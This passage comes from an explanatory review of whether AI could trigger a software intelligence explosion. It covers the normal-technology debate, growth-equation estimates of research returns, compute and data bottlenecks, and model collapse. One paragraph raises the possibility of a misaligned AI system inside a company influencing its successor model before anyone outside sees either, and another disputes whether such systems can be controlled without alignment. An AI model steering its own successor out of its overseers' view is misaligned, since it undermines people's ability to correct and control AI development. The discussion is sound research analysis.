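Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject a fast takeoff without expecting AI progress to stop. They compare AI to electricity and think that it will transform society over decades. Kapoor's co-author, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divides the route from an invention to its effects into four stages:

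1. Researchers improve the underlying methods, such as language models.
2. Companies turn them into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn what the products are good for.
4. Organisations, professions and laws adapt.

The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric power but kept the old layout, which did not work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories that used electricity wherever they needed it, along with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects AI to require similar changes, however quickly the models improve.

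Unreliability also limits the use of AI agents in high-stakes work. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. A hospital could safely use the first kind of agent for the tasks it can do, but it could not safely use the second kind. Narayanan reports that in models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

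Some barriers to adoption are easier to remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching between models automatically, apparently because many people had needed a more convenient product rather than decades of social change.

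Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power over the world. Even a brilliant AI would need clinical trials to learn whether a drug works, and these often take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Nothing can forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors grow too quickly. Yudkowsky had already objected that having limits doesn't make something harmless, since a supernova's heat is finite but still destructive. An AI that cannot predict next year's weather may still be able to design a better AI.

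### The replies from AI 2027 and others

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". The project's members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and the resulting models to be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI cannot do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they had barely discussed the loop because improving an AI's design does not remove external obstacles.

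Each side relies on an assumption the other rejects. The AI Futures Project cites its own forecasts as evidence that the loop will produce such models. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of technologies like electricity, which could not research their own improvement. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

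Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that people faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, as well as biology. A fair test, though, has to limit the human team to simple tools, because people who merely repeat an AI's forecast will always do as well as the AI.

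### Does slow adoption limit a loop inside one company?

Slow adoption of AI in other industries does not directly limit recursive self-improvement. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers, doctors and patients, whereas an AI company can often decide for itself to use AI to develop its next model. The company already has the code and the chips, and can tolerate unreliable agents if automated tests catch their mistakes. However, it may struggle to pay for more chips if customers are slow to buy its products.

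Narayanan's stronger argument is that AI might speed up AI research only modestly if people still had to choose the experiments and interpret the results. In software engineering, he estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job, with the rest spent deciding what to build and delivering a product that the engineers can stand behind. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast. He expects choosing experiments and interpreting results to be hard to automate because no quick test shows whether an idea is truly creative. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

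He also warns that a company could announce recursive self-improvement after achieving very little. Its model might suggest thousands of small changes, test them automatically and keep the best, much as older programs did. Coming close to full automation of AI research would be a far greater achievement, because AI would have to replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose work improves it.

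*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives another reason why a self-improvement loop inside a data centre might not produce superintelligence. Models need practice to become good at most tasks, and AI companies lack the data for most of that practice. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples. Simulations would not solve the problem either, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand. General superintelligence would therefore require slow and expensive experience in the real world.

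By this argument, the outside world could limit even a company that had automated its research, but the limit might be weaker than it seems. AI products already have hundreds of millions of users, and a company could train one model on what many copies had learned. Programming, hacking and some AI research also provide quick feedback inside a data centre. The loop might therefore produce a system with the uneven abilities that Chan and colleagues expect, and such a system could be very dangerous without being a general superintelligence.

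### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory. He said that the framework would hold "unless and until" a discontinuity, perhaps caused by self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

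Narayanan's exception for self-improvement is a significant concession, even though the term can mean very little. It implies that AI might be able to remove the obstacles outside the laboratory by improving itself. He still denies that superintelligence would follow automatically, and he expects the economic changes to take a couple of decades.

The two have also changed their minds about adoption. They first attributed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast to a cognitive bias. They now accept that people can use new AI features as soon as companies release them, and that this has probably made adoption slightly faster. But they still say that changing habits and organisations takes much longer.

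### Slow progress and serious harm

Thorstad thinks the case for an AI catastrophe is much harder to make without an intelligence explosion. Its supporters would then have to explain how one system could dominate when rivals have time to catch up, and how ordinary powers such as hacking or money could destroy humanity. They would also have to show why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a later, better-informed generation. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the Into AI Safety podcast, he argues for focusing on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

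The first of these questions is less of a problem for Christiano and for Kulveit and colleagues, because their scenarios do not require a single system to dominate. The third is also a weaker objection to their scenarios, since people may lose the power to respond while they wait for better information.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect serious harms from AI that do not depend on superintelligence. People and organisations could use AI for mass surveillance, for example, or to strengthen authoritarian governments. Technology can cause serious harm even when machines do not seek power, as the terrible working conditions of the Industrial Revolution show. Since such effects are hard to predict, they want governments to build resilience, the ability to adapt and recover when something goes wrong. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to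 laws against existing harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not seem particularly hard or seem to require a scientific breakthrough. Readers can accept their argument about slow economic change and still doubt this one. It is especially doubtful inside an AI company, where a misaligned system could influence its successor long before the public used either of them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, but using a model for research inside the company is already a form of deployment.

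Narayanan does fear a future in which AI owns and runs companies. He calls it dystopian even if the AI is aligned, because people would already have lost dignity and democratic control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar danger, but Narayanan thinks policy and politics can still prevent it.

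## Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows?

People who expect a software intelligence explosion and people who doubt it mostly agree that research gets harder as a field matures. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The paper found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. Thorstad's figure for computer chips, an 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014, comes from this paper.

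The growing difficulty of finding new ideas prevents a runaway only if it outpaces the growth of the research workforce. Once AI automates research, every improvement in the software could enlarge that workforce.

### The growth equation

Economists compare the two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

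- *A* is the quality of the software, usually measured as algorithmic efficiency. If *A* doubles, reaching a given level of capability takes half as much computation. d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* rises.
- *E* is research labour, the effective number of researchers, whether human or AI.
- λ (lambda) is the benefit of extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
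- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the top of this fraction stays the same while the bottom rises, so growth slows whenever β is above 0. Bloom and colleagues documented this problem, and societies have so far dealt with it by hiring more researchers. Growth stays steady if *E*^λ rises exactly as fast as *A*^β, which means software quality grows λ/β times as fast as research labour. The ratio λ/β is called *r*, the returns to research effort, and researchers can estimate it from past data. If software quality doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, *r* was 2.

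Ideas can get harder to find even when *r* is far above 1, as happened with computer chips, the most famous example of diminishing returns. If chips doubled in density every two years between 1971 and 2014, they doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes *r* roughly 5. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by research spending, which includes equipment, so *r* for labour alone would be lower. Chip progress also did not run away, because better chips did not do the work of chip designers.

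After full automation, better software does supply the labour. If AI researchers need half as much computation to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Labour is then proportional to software quality, or *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. Progress therefore accelerates only if *r*, the ratio λ/β, is above 1.

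Suppose λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6. When software quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.87 and the greater difficulty divides it by 1.52, so the next doubling goes 23 per cent faster. If the two values are swapped, it goes 19 per cent slower. Burtsev's reproduction number compares a boost with a difficulty in the same way.

The formula describes a company that has automated all its research. While people still do part of the work, AI labour is only part of *E*, so the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that today's loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

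### Estimates of *r*

The most widely cited estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared efficiency gains with growth in research effort for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9.

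The estimate for language models is the most favourable to an explosion, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, so acceleration and fading are both well within the range. All three intervals assume that the model and the data are sound, and Ho and Whitfill spend much of their article explaining why readers should have only limited trust in either.

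To measure research effort, they counted papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers filed under both natural language processing and deep learning. Counting papers usefully gives more weight to productive researchers, but it leaves out company staff who train models and publish nothing, as well as useful work in other fields. For example, modern language models rely on residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision.

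An estimate of *r* depends only on growth rates, so a count that missed half the researchers would not distort it if that half grew at the same rate as the rest, but nobody knows whether it did. The data on research output are also thin. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that software progressed at a constant pace.

They also tried a method that does not depend on papers, using OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models rose about threefold. To combine staff and computing into one input, they weighted each by its share of research costs. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, and after some adjustments they gave computing a weight of 0.67. With each growth factor expressed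 as a natural logarithm, the calculation is:

*r* = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, but the 1.1 in the numerator, which corresponds to a threefold gain in efficiency each year, is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold, which give an *r* of 1.09 and 2.0 in the same formula. A small change in the estimate of past progress is therefore enough to change the prediction from a loop that fades to one that accelerates.

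Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period these estimates cover, and some of the apparent software gains may have been possible only because there were more chips. The transformer, for example, the design behind modern language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer such improvements, so estimates of *r* from past data are probably too high.

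Davidson, who studies these models at the research organisation Forethought, offers a similar explanation. Each jump in hardware may have given researchers a fresh supply of easy discoveries, because nobody had yet looked for algorithms that work at that scale. He cites two estimates of how quickly algorithms became more efficient on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held capability fixed, which largely removes the effect of growing hardware, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. If the slower figure is right and research effort is unchanged, *r* falls by 44 per cent, which would lower an estimate of 1.6 to 0.9.

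Other errors would make *r* look too low. Most estimates ignore improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use. Universities have probably added researchers and computers more slowly than the companies have, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise *r*. But ideas from universities may be less useful to the companies, since nobody has tested them in the largest training runs.

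In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson also compared past efficiency gains with the growth of research effort and concluded that automated research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper for a more modest finding, that software progress has not been able to accelerate without the extra feedback loop that automated research would add.

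The evidence gives modest support to an *r* above 1 when researchers and computing power grow together. It is much less informative about a loop in which only the labour grows. Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for a fixed stock of chips divides their estimates of *r* by three, which puts them all below 1.

### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues set the problem of fixed chips aside and work out what the central estimates would mean. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. The calculation has four steps:

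1. The exponent λ − β is 0.39, so every doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, which the authors round up to nine.
4. They estimate that training efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation takes that long, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

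At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Two months later the formula gives infinity. Ord stresses that this would also require the generation time to shrink towards zero. Progress would have to fall below the formula's prediction before then.

The λ of 1.40 in this example is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A small team may well benefit that much from a second specialist, but it would be strange if doubling a workforce of millions of AI researchers had the same effect. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic.

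They attribute this to a shortage of data. When software and research effort both grow at a steady rate, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β but not either value alone. A λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.505 would fit the same growth rates and give the same *r* as 1.40 with 1.01. Ho and Whitfill hope the ratio is roughly right even if the separate values are wrong.

The ratio determines whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, which is half as large in the second case. Ord's paper uses *r* for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in the same cases but varies with the difference, not the ratio. The table below shows how much the difference matters. The first row comes from Chan and colleagues, and the others apply their method to different values.

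| λ | λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Total gain in software quality by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.70 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 months | 130,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 1.9 | 79% | 20 months | 1,000-fold |
| 0.70 | 1.2 | 92% | 52 months | 370-million-fold |

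With a more realistic λ and the same *r*, the tenfold acceleration takes 32 months instead of 17. That is still very fast by ordinary standards, but a government that noticed the acceleration at the start would have 15 more months to respond. The last two rows cover the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, so someone who accepts their results and doubts only the high value of λ could expect the acceleration to take from 20 months to more than four years.

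All these times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models, and 2.5-fold for pretraining the largest ones, to tenfold for the whole development process. Efficiency doubles every 9.1 months at 2.5-fold a year and every 3.6 months at tenfold. If the first doubling takes 9.1 or 3.6 months instead of 4.5, the 17 months in the first row becomes 35 or 14, respectively.

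A more important assumption is that research goes no faster on the first day of full automation than it does now. A company that could suddenly run millions of AI researchers might speed up immediately. If research became four times as fast overnight, the 32 months in the third row would shrink to eight, and progress would end up 40 times as fast as today.

With a large enough initial jump in research speed, years of progress could fit into months even if *r* were below 1. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so *r* is 0.75, and full automation makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows from the start. Even so, the company completes 11 doublings in the first 11 months, which would take more than four years at today's pace.

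Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of advances compressed into months, requires a self-sustaining acceleration. This example suggests otherwise, since it meets their definition without one. The starting jump may be less likely than an *r* above 1, because it depends on how much a huge workforce can do with the chips it has. But sceptics who have shown only that *r* is below 1 still have to rule out the jump.

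### Efficiency and intelligence

The equation works best when *A* stands for inference efficiency, the amount of useful work a company can get from the chips that run its models. If this doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so *E* is proportional to *A*.

Gains in training efficiency are harder to translate into labour. They let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, which gives it better AI researchers but not more of them. To keep the equation simple, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It matters a great deal because existing estimates of *r* for AI use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether inference efficiency has the same returns.

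Ord concludes that models of this kind describe an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. After ten doublings of *A*, a company could have a thousand times as many AI researchers, none of them cleverer than the first. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of the 2019 model GPT-2 would probably change very little.

Ord thinks the equation may still give a lower bound, because an AI workforce could work on intelligence as well as efficiency, and presumably would when that helped more. This is reasonable if the labour explosion would happen, but if scarce chips or a low λ would stop it, the equation is too optimistic to be a lower bound.

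Including intelligence in the model could raise or lower *r*. A cleverer researcher might find ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach, and each gain would then add more to the workforce than the equation allows. But if *A* measured intelligence, it would probably have grown much more slowly in the past than efficiency did. The same research effort would then have produced less, and *r* would be lower.

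Economists designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, it might grow a thousandfold in a year. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that infinitely many would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't do this in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

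The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that avoids this problem. In his model, the benefit of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is. A sudden increase in researchers brings some quick progress, then little more until the software has improved. This is more realistic, but it adds another quantity that researchers would have to estimate from the same poor data.

### The ceiling on software progress

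However high *r* is at the start, it must eventually fall below 1, because any given task requires a minimum amount of computation and software cannot improve beyond that point. Ord points out that even if the explosive formula were accurate only briefly before growth levelled off, it could still cover a very large range of capabilities, since so much of the growth happens near the end.

The last column of the table shows how much software has to improve before progress is ten times faster, which matters if there is a ceiling on software improvement. With a λ of 1.40, the required gain is only 370-fold. A gain of that size has a precedent, since Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With a λ of 0.70 and an *r* of 1.2, the required gain is 370-million-fold, and nobody knows whether that much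 improvement is possible. A lower λ therefore makes an explosion slower and makes it more likely that discoveries will run out before it gets going.

Suppose that the best possible software is 10,000 times as efficient as the software a company has when it automates its research. That leaves about 13 doublings of efficiency, which would take people five years at one doubling every 4.5 months. Automation might compress those five years of progress into a few months, but a loop driven by software alone could not produce ten years of progress, because the software would reach its limit first. If the best possible software were a billion times as efficient, 30 doublings would remain, or about 11 years of progress at the same rate.

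*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a second Forethought model, which includes the ceiling. The outcome depends on how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, the value of *r*, and the distance to the limits of software. As the software approaches those limits, *r* falls and progress slows. None of the three inputs is known, so Davidson and Houlden chose a plausible range for each and ran the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

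They estimate about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, which came from both better software and growing computing power. In the model, all of the progress has to come from better software.

These percentages summarise the authors' judgement about three uncertain quantities and are not measured frequencies. Their central expectation is a burst of several years' worth of progress that then slows down, rather than the unlimited growth that the equation alone predicts. Whether that burst would be enough to produce superintelligence depends on how capable AI already is when it begins.

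## Can limits on compute, data and time stop the loop?

In the growth equation, the only input to research is labour. Real AI research also needs chips to test ideas, data to train on, and time for each test to finish. A company that automated its research might multiply its workforce within months through better software, but that software would not produce more chips and might not shorten every test.

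### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If every idea needs one experiment, another 900 researchers add nothing, because the company can still test only 100 ideas a week. Economists would call labour and compute complements in this case. But the new researchers might choose better experiments, or design smaller ones that answer the same question. If they can do this well enough, labour and compute are substitutes, and research can keep speeding up on the same chips.

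The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. In a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, research effort is:

effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour. With both starting at 1 and compute fixed, a growing workforce multiplies effort as follows:

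| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If compute and research labor are complements, the speed-up has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be high. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.8, an enormous workforce could still fit a year of research into about three weeks, if progress rose in proportion to overall research effort. The argument that scarce chips rule out an explosion therefore requires σ to be well below 1.

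Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for a company with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to be higher, because labour is only part of the effort. If compute makes up two-thirds of the effort, *r* would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, effort eventually stops growing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion unaided.

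### Two estimates from the same four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. If one can easily replace the other, a company should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper.

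Their first estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be strong substitutes, so scarce chips would not stop the loop.

The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute and the largest training runs both grow tenfold, this number stays the same. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

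Both estimates are based on the same history, in which companies used far more compute per employee as its price fell. Companies may have been using cheaper compute to replace some of their employees' work. Or they may have needed more compute because small experiments no longer taught them enough about ever larger models. If the second explanation is right, the price of a useful experiment rose faster than wages even as compute became cheaper.

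The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also holds constant the number of large experiments, which the second estimate depends on. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

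The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues see arguments both ways. Small tests may be a poor guide to what works at the frontier, yet researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small models, to predict how well larger ones will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size test, which would be a large one-off gain. In the second version of the model, the loop would keep accelerating only if AI researchers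 got steadily better at learning from small tests. More efficient algorithms would not be enough, because they improve the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion.

AI companies could find out much more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Theoretical work has not filled the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour as AI gets cheaper and more capable, but leaves bottlenecks in experimental and training compute to future research.

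### Algorithms that work only at large scale

A shortage of chips may limit how much a better algorithm helps, as well as how quickly researchers can find one. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace where that gain came from.

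Researchers replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier design that reads text one piece at a time, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of them overlapped.

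Much more of the efficiency gain appeared at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. For the larger training runs of 2017, the estimated difference is 77 times. Efficiency also improved when developers learned to divide a training budget better between a larger model and more data, which also helped most in large runs.

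These two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct at the scale of 2023. They reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain, well short of 22,000, and even that relies on extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. But if they are right, much of the progress that looked like many separate discoveries came from a few whose benefits grew with scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have widened after 2017 even if nobody had invented anything else, because the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold each year.

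Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show how this could stall a loop:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets. If *T* is 100 and *A* is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling *A* to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling *A* again adds nothing, because the company does not have enough compute to use the better algorithms. If it then doubles its compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000. If compute had stayed at 100 because the stock of chips was fixed, even a million brilliant AI researchers inventing better algorithms could not have raised capability above 10,000.

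Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this argument. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their training runs to grow. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, but an AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would look for those methods. University groups with few chips already do so to some extent. The reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. Past progress, made while compute was growing, is therefore a poor guide to a software-only loop, and forecasts based on it could be too high or too low.

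### Where AI can make its own training data

Today's models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, AI can generate much of its own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, an automatic checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. For a program, the checker may be a set of tests, and for a formal proof, it is software that verifies every step. The model can surpass the human examples it learned from because the checker can mark an answer right or wrong without being able to solve the problem.

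Parts of AI research suit this method well. An agent can change some training code, run it, and see within hours whether a small model learned faster. In biology, a result may take months and still be ambiguous. Ord thinks performance might level off wherever there is no clear way to score an answer, even with unlimited computing power.

A loop that only improved algorithms could therefore run on data from inside the company, while progress in other fields would still depend on practice in the real world. Cunningham and colleagues point out that computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

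Researchers disagree about how much of past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most "algorithmic" progress was really better data. Developers can seemingly make some of these gains only once, such as by filtering poor text out of the training set, but AI may be able to help build new training tasks for later models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that most algorithmic advances let models learn more from the data they have. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

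### Model collapse

A model that learns from earlier models' unchecked output can get worse. Shumailov and colleagues made this problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which *Nature* published in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

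When each model learns only from text written by the previous one, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose one article in 1,000 is about an unusual disease, and each model learns from 1,000 articles. Even if every model reproduces exactly the proportions it saw, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first batch contains nothing about the disease. No later model can then learn about it. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 84 per cent. Common subjects survive for much longer, so the text becomes more uniform. Errors also accumulate.

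In the same experiment, quality declined only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation's training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each batch of generated text to all the earlier data instead of replacing that data. In the simplest case they analysed mathematically, successive generations contribute errors in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the first generation's error. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error and the total grows without limit.

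Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that selecting generated data with a verifier, even an imperfect one, can also prevent the decline. AI companies can keep their original data and throw out bad answers, so collapse is mainly a danger of careless training, not a general barrier to recursive self-improvement. But preventing a decline is easier than improving a model. A model that trains on a mixture of old data and its own essays may stay as good as it was without learning anything new.

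### When growth could become infinite

Each improvement also takes time to make and to put into use. Ord examines this constraint, starting with models in which capability grows smoothly. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up the times for all possible gains, from the starting level *A*₀ upwards, gives:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

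Capability becomes infinite at a definite date if *f*(*A*) stays positive and this total is finite. The total is finite for *f*(*A*) = *A*² and infinite for *f*(*A*) = *A*, which is why only one of the two versions of Bostrom's formula reaches infinite capability at a definite date.

It is tempting to assume that anything faster than exponential growth must end in infinity. Ord's counterexample is:

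d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

In this case capability squares itself at regular intervals. If *t* is in years, each squaring takes a little over eight months, so capability that starts at 10 rises to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, and reaches 10 quadrillion in under three years. The growth rate keeps rising, but capability is still finite on every date. Such growth might occur if the number of AI researchers kept rising and each one benefited slightly from the others' discoveries, so that each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of their number.

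This case cannot arise in models that use only powers of *A*, because in them all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that it becomes the normal case once a model includes the generation time, since each successor has to be ready before it can help build the next one.

Two hypothetical companies each double their AI's capability on every turn of the loop. One takes three months for every turn. The other takes six months for the first turn, three for the second, one and a half for the third, and so on.

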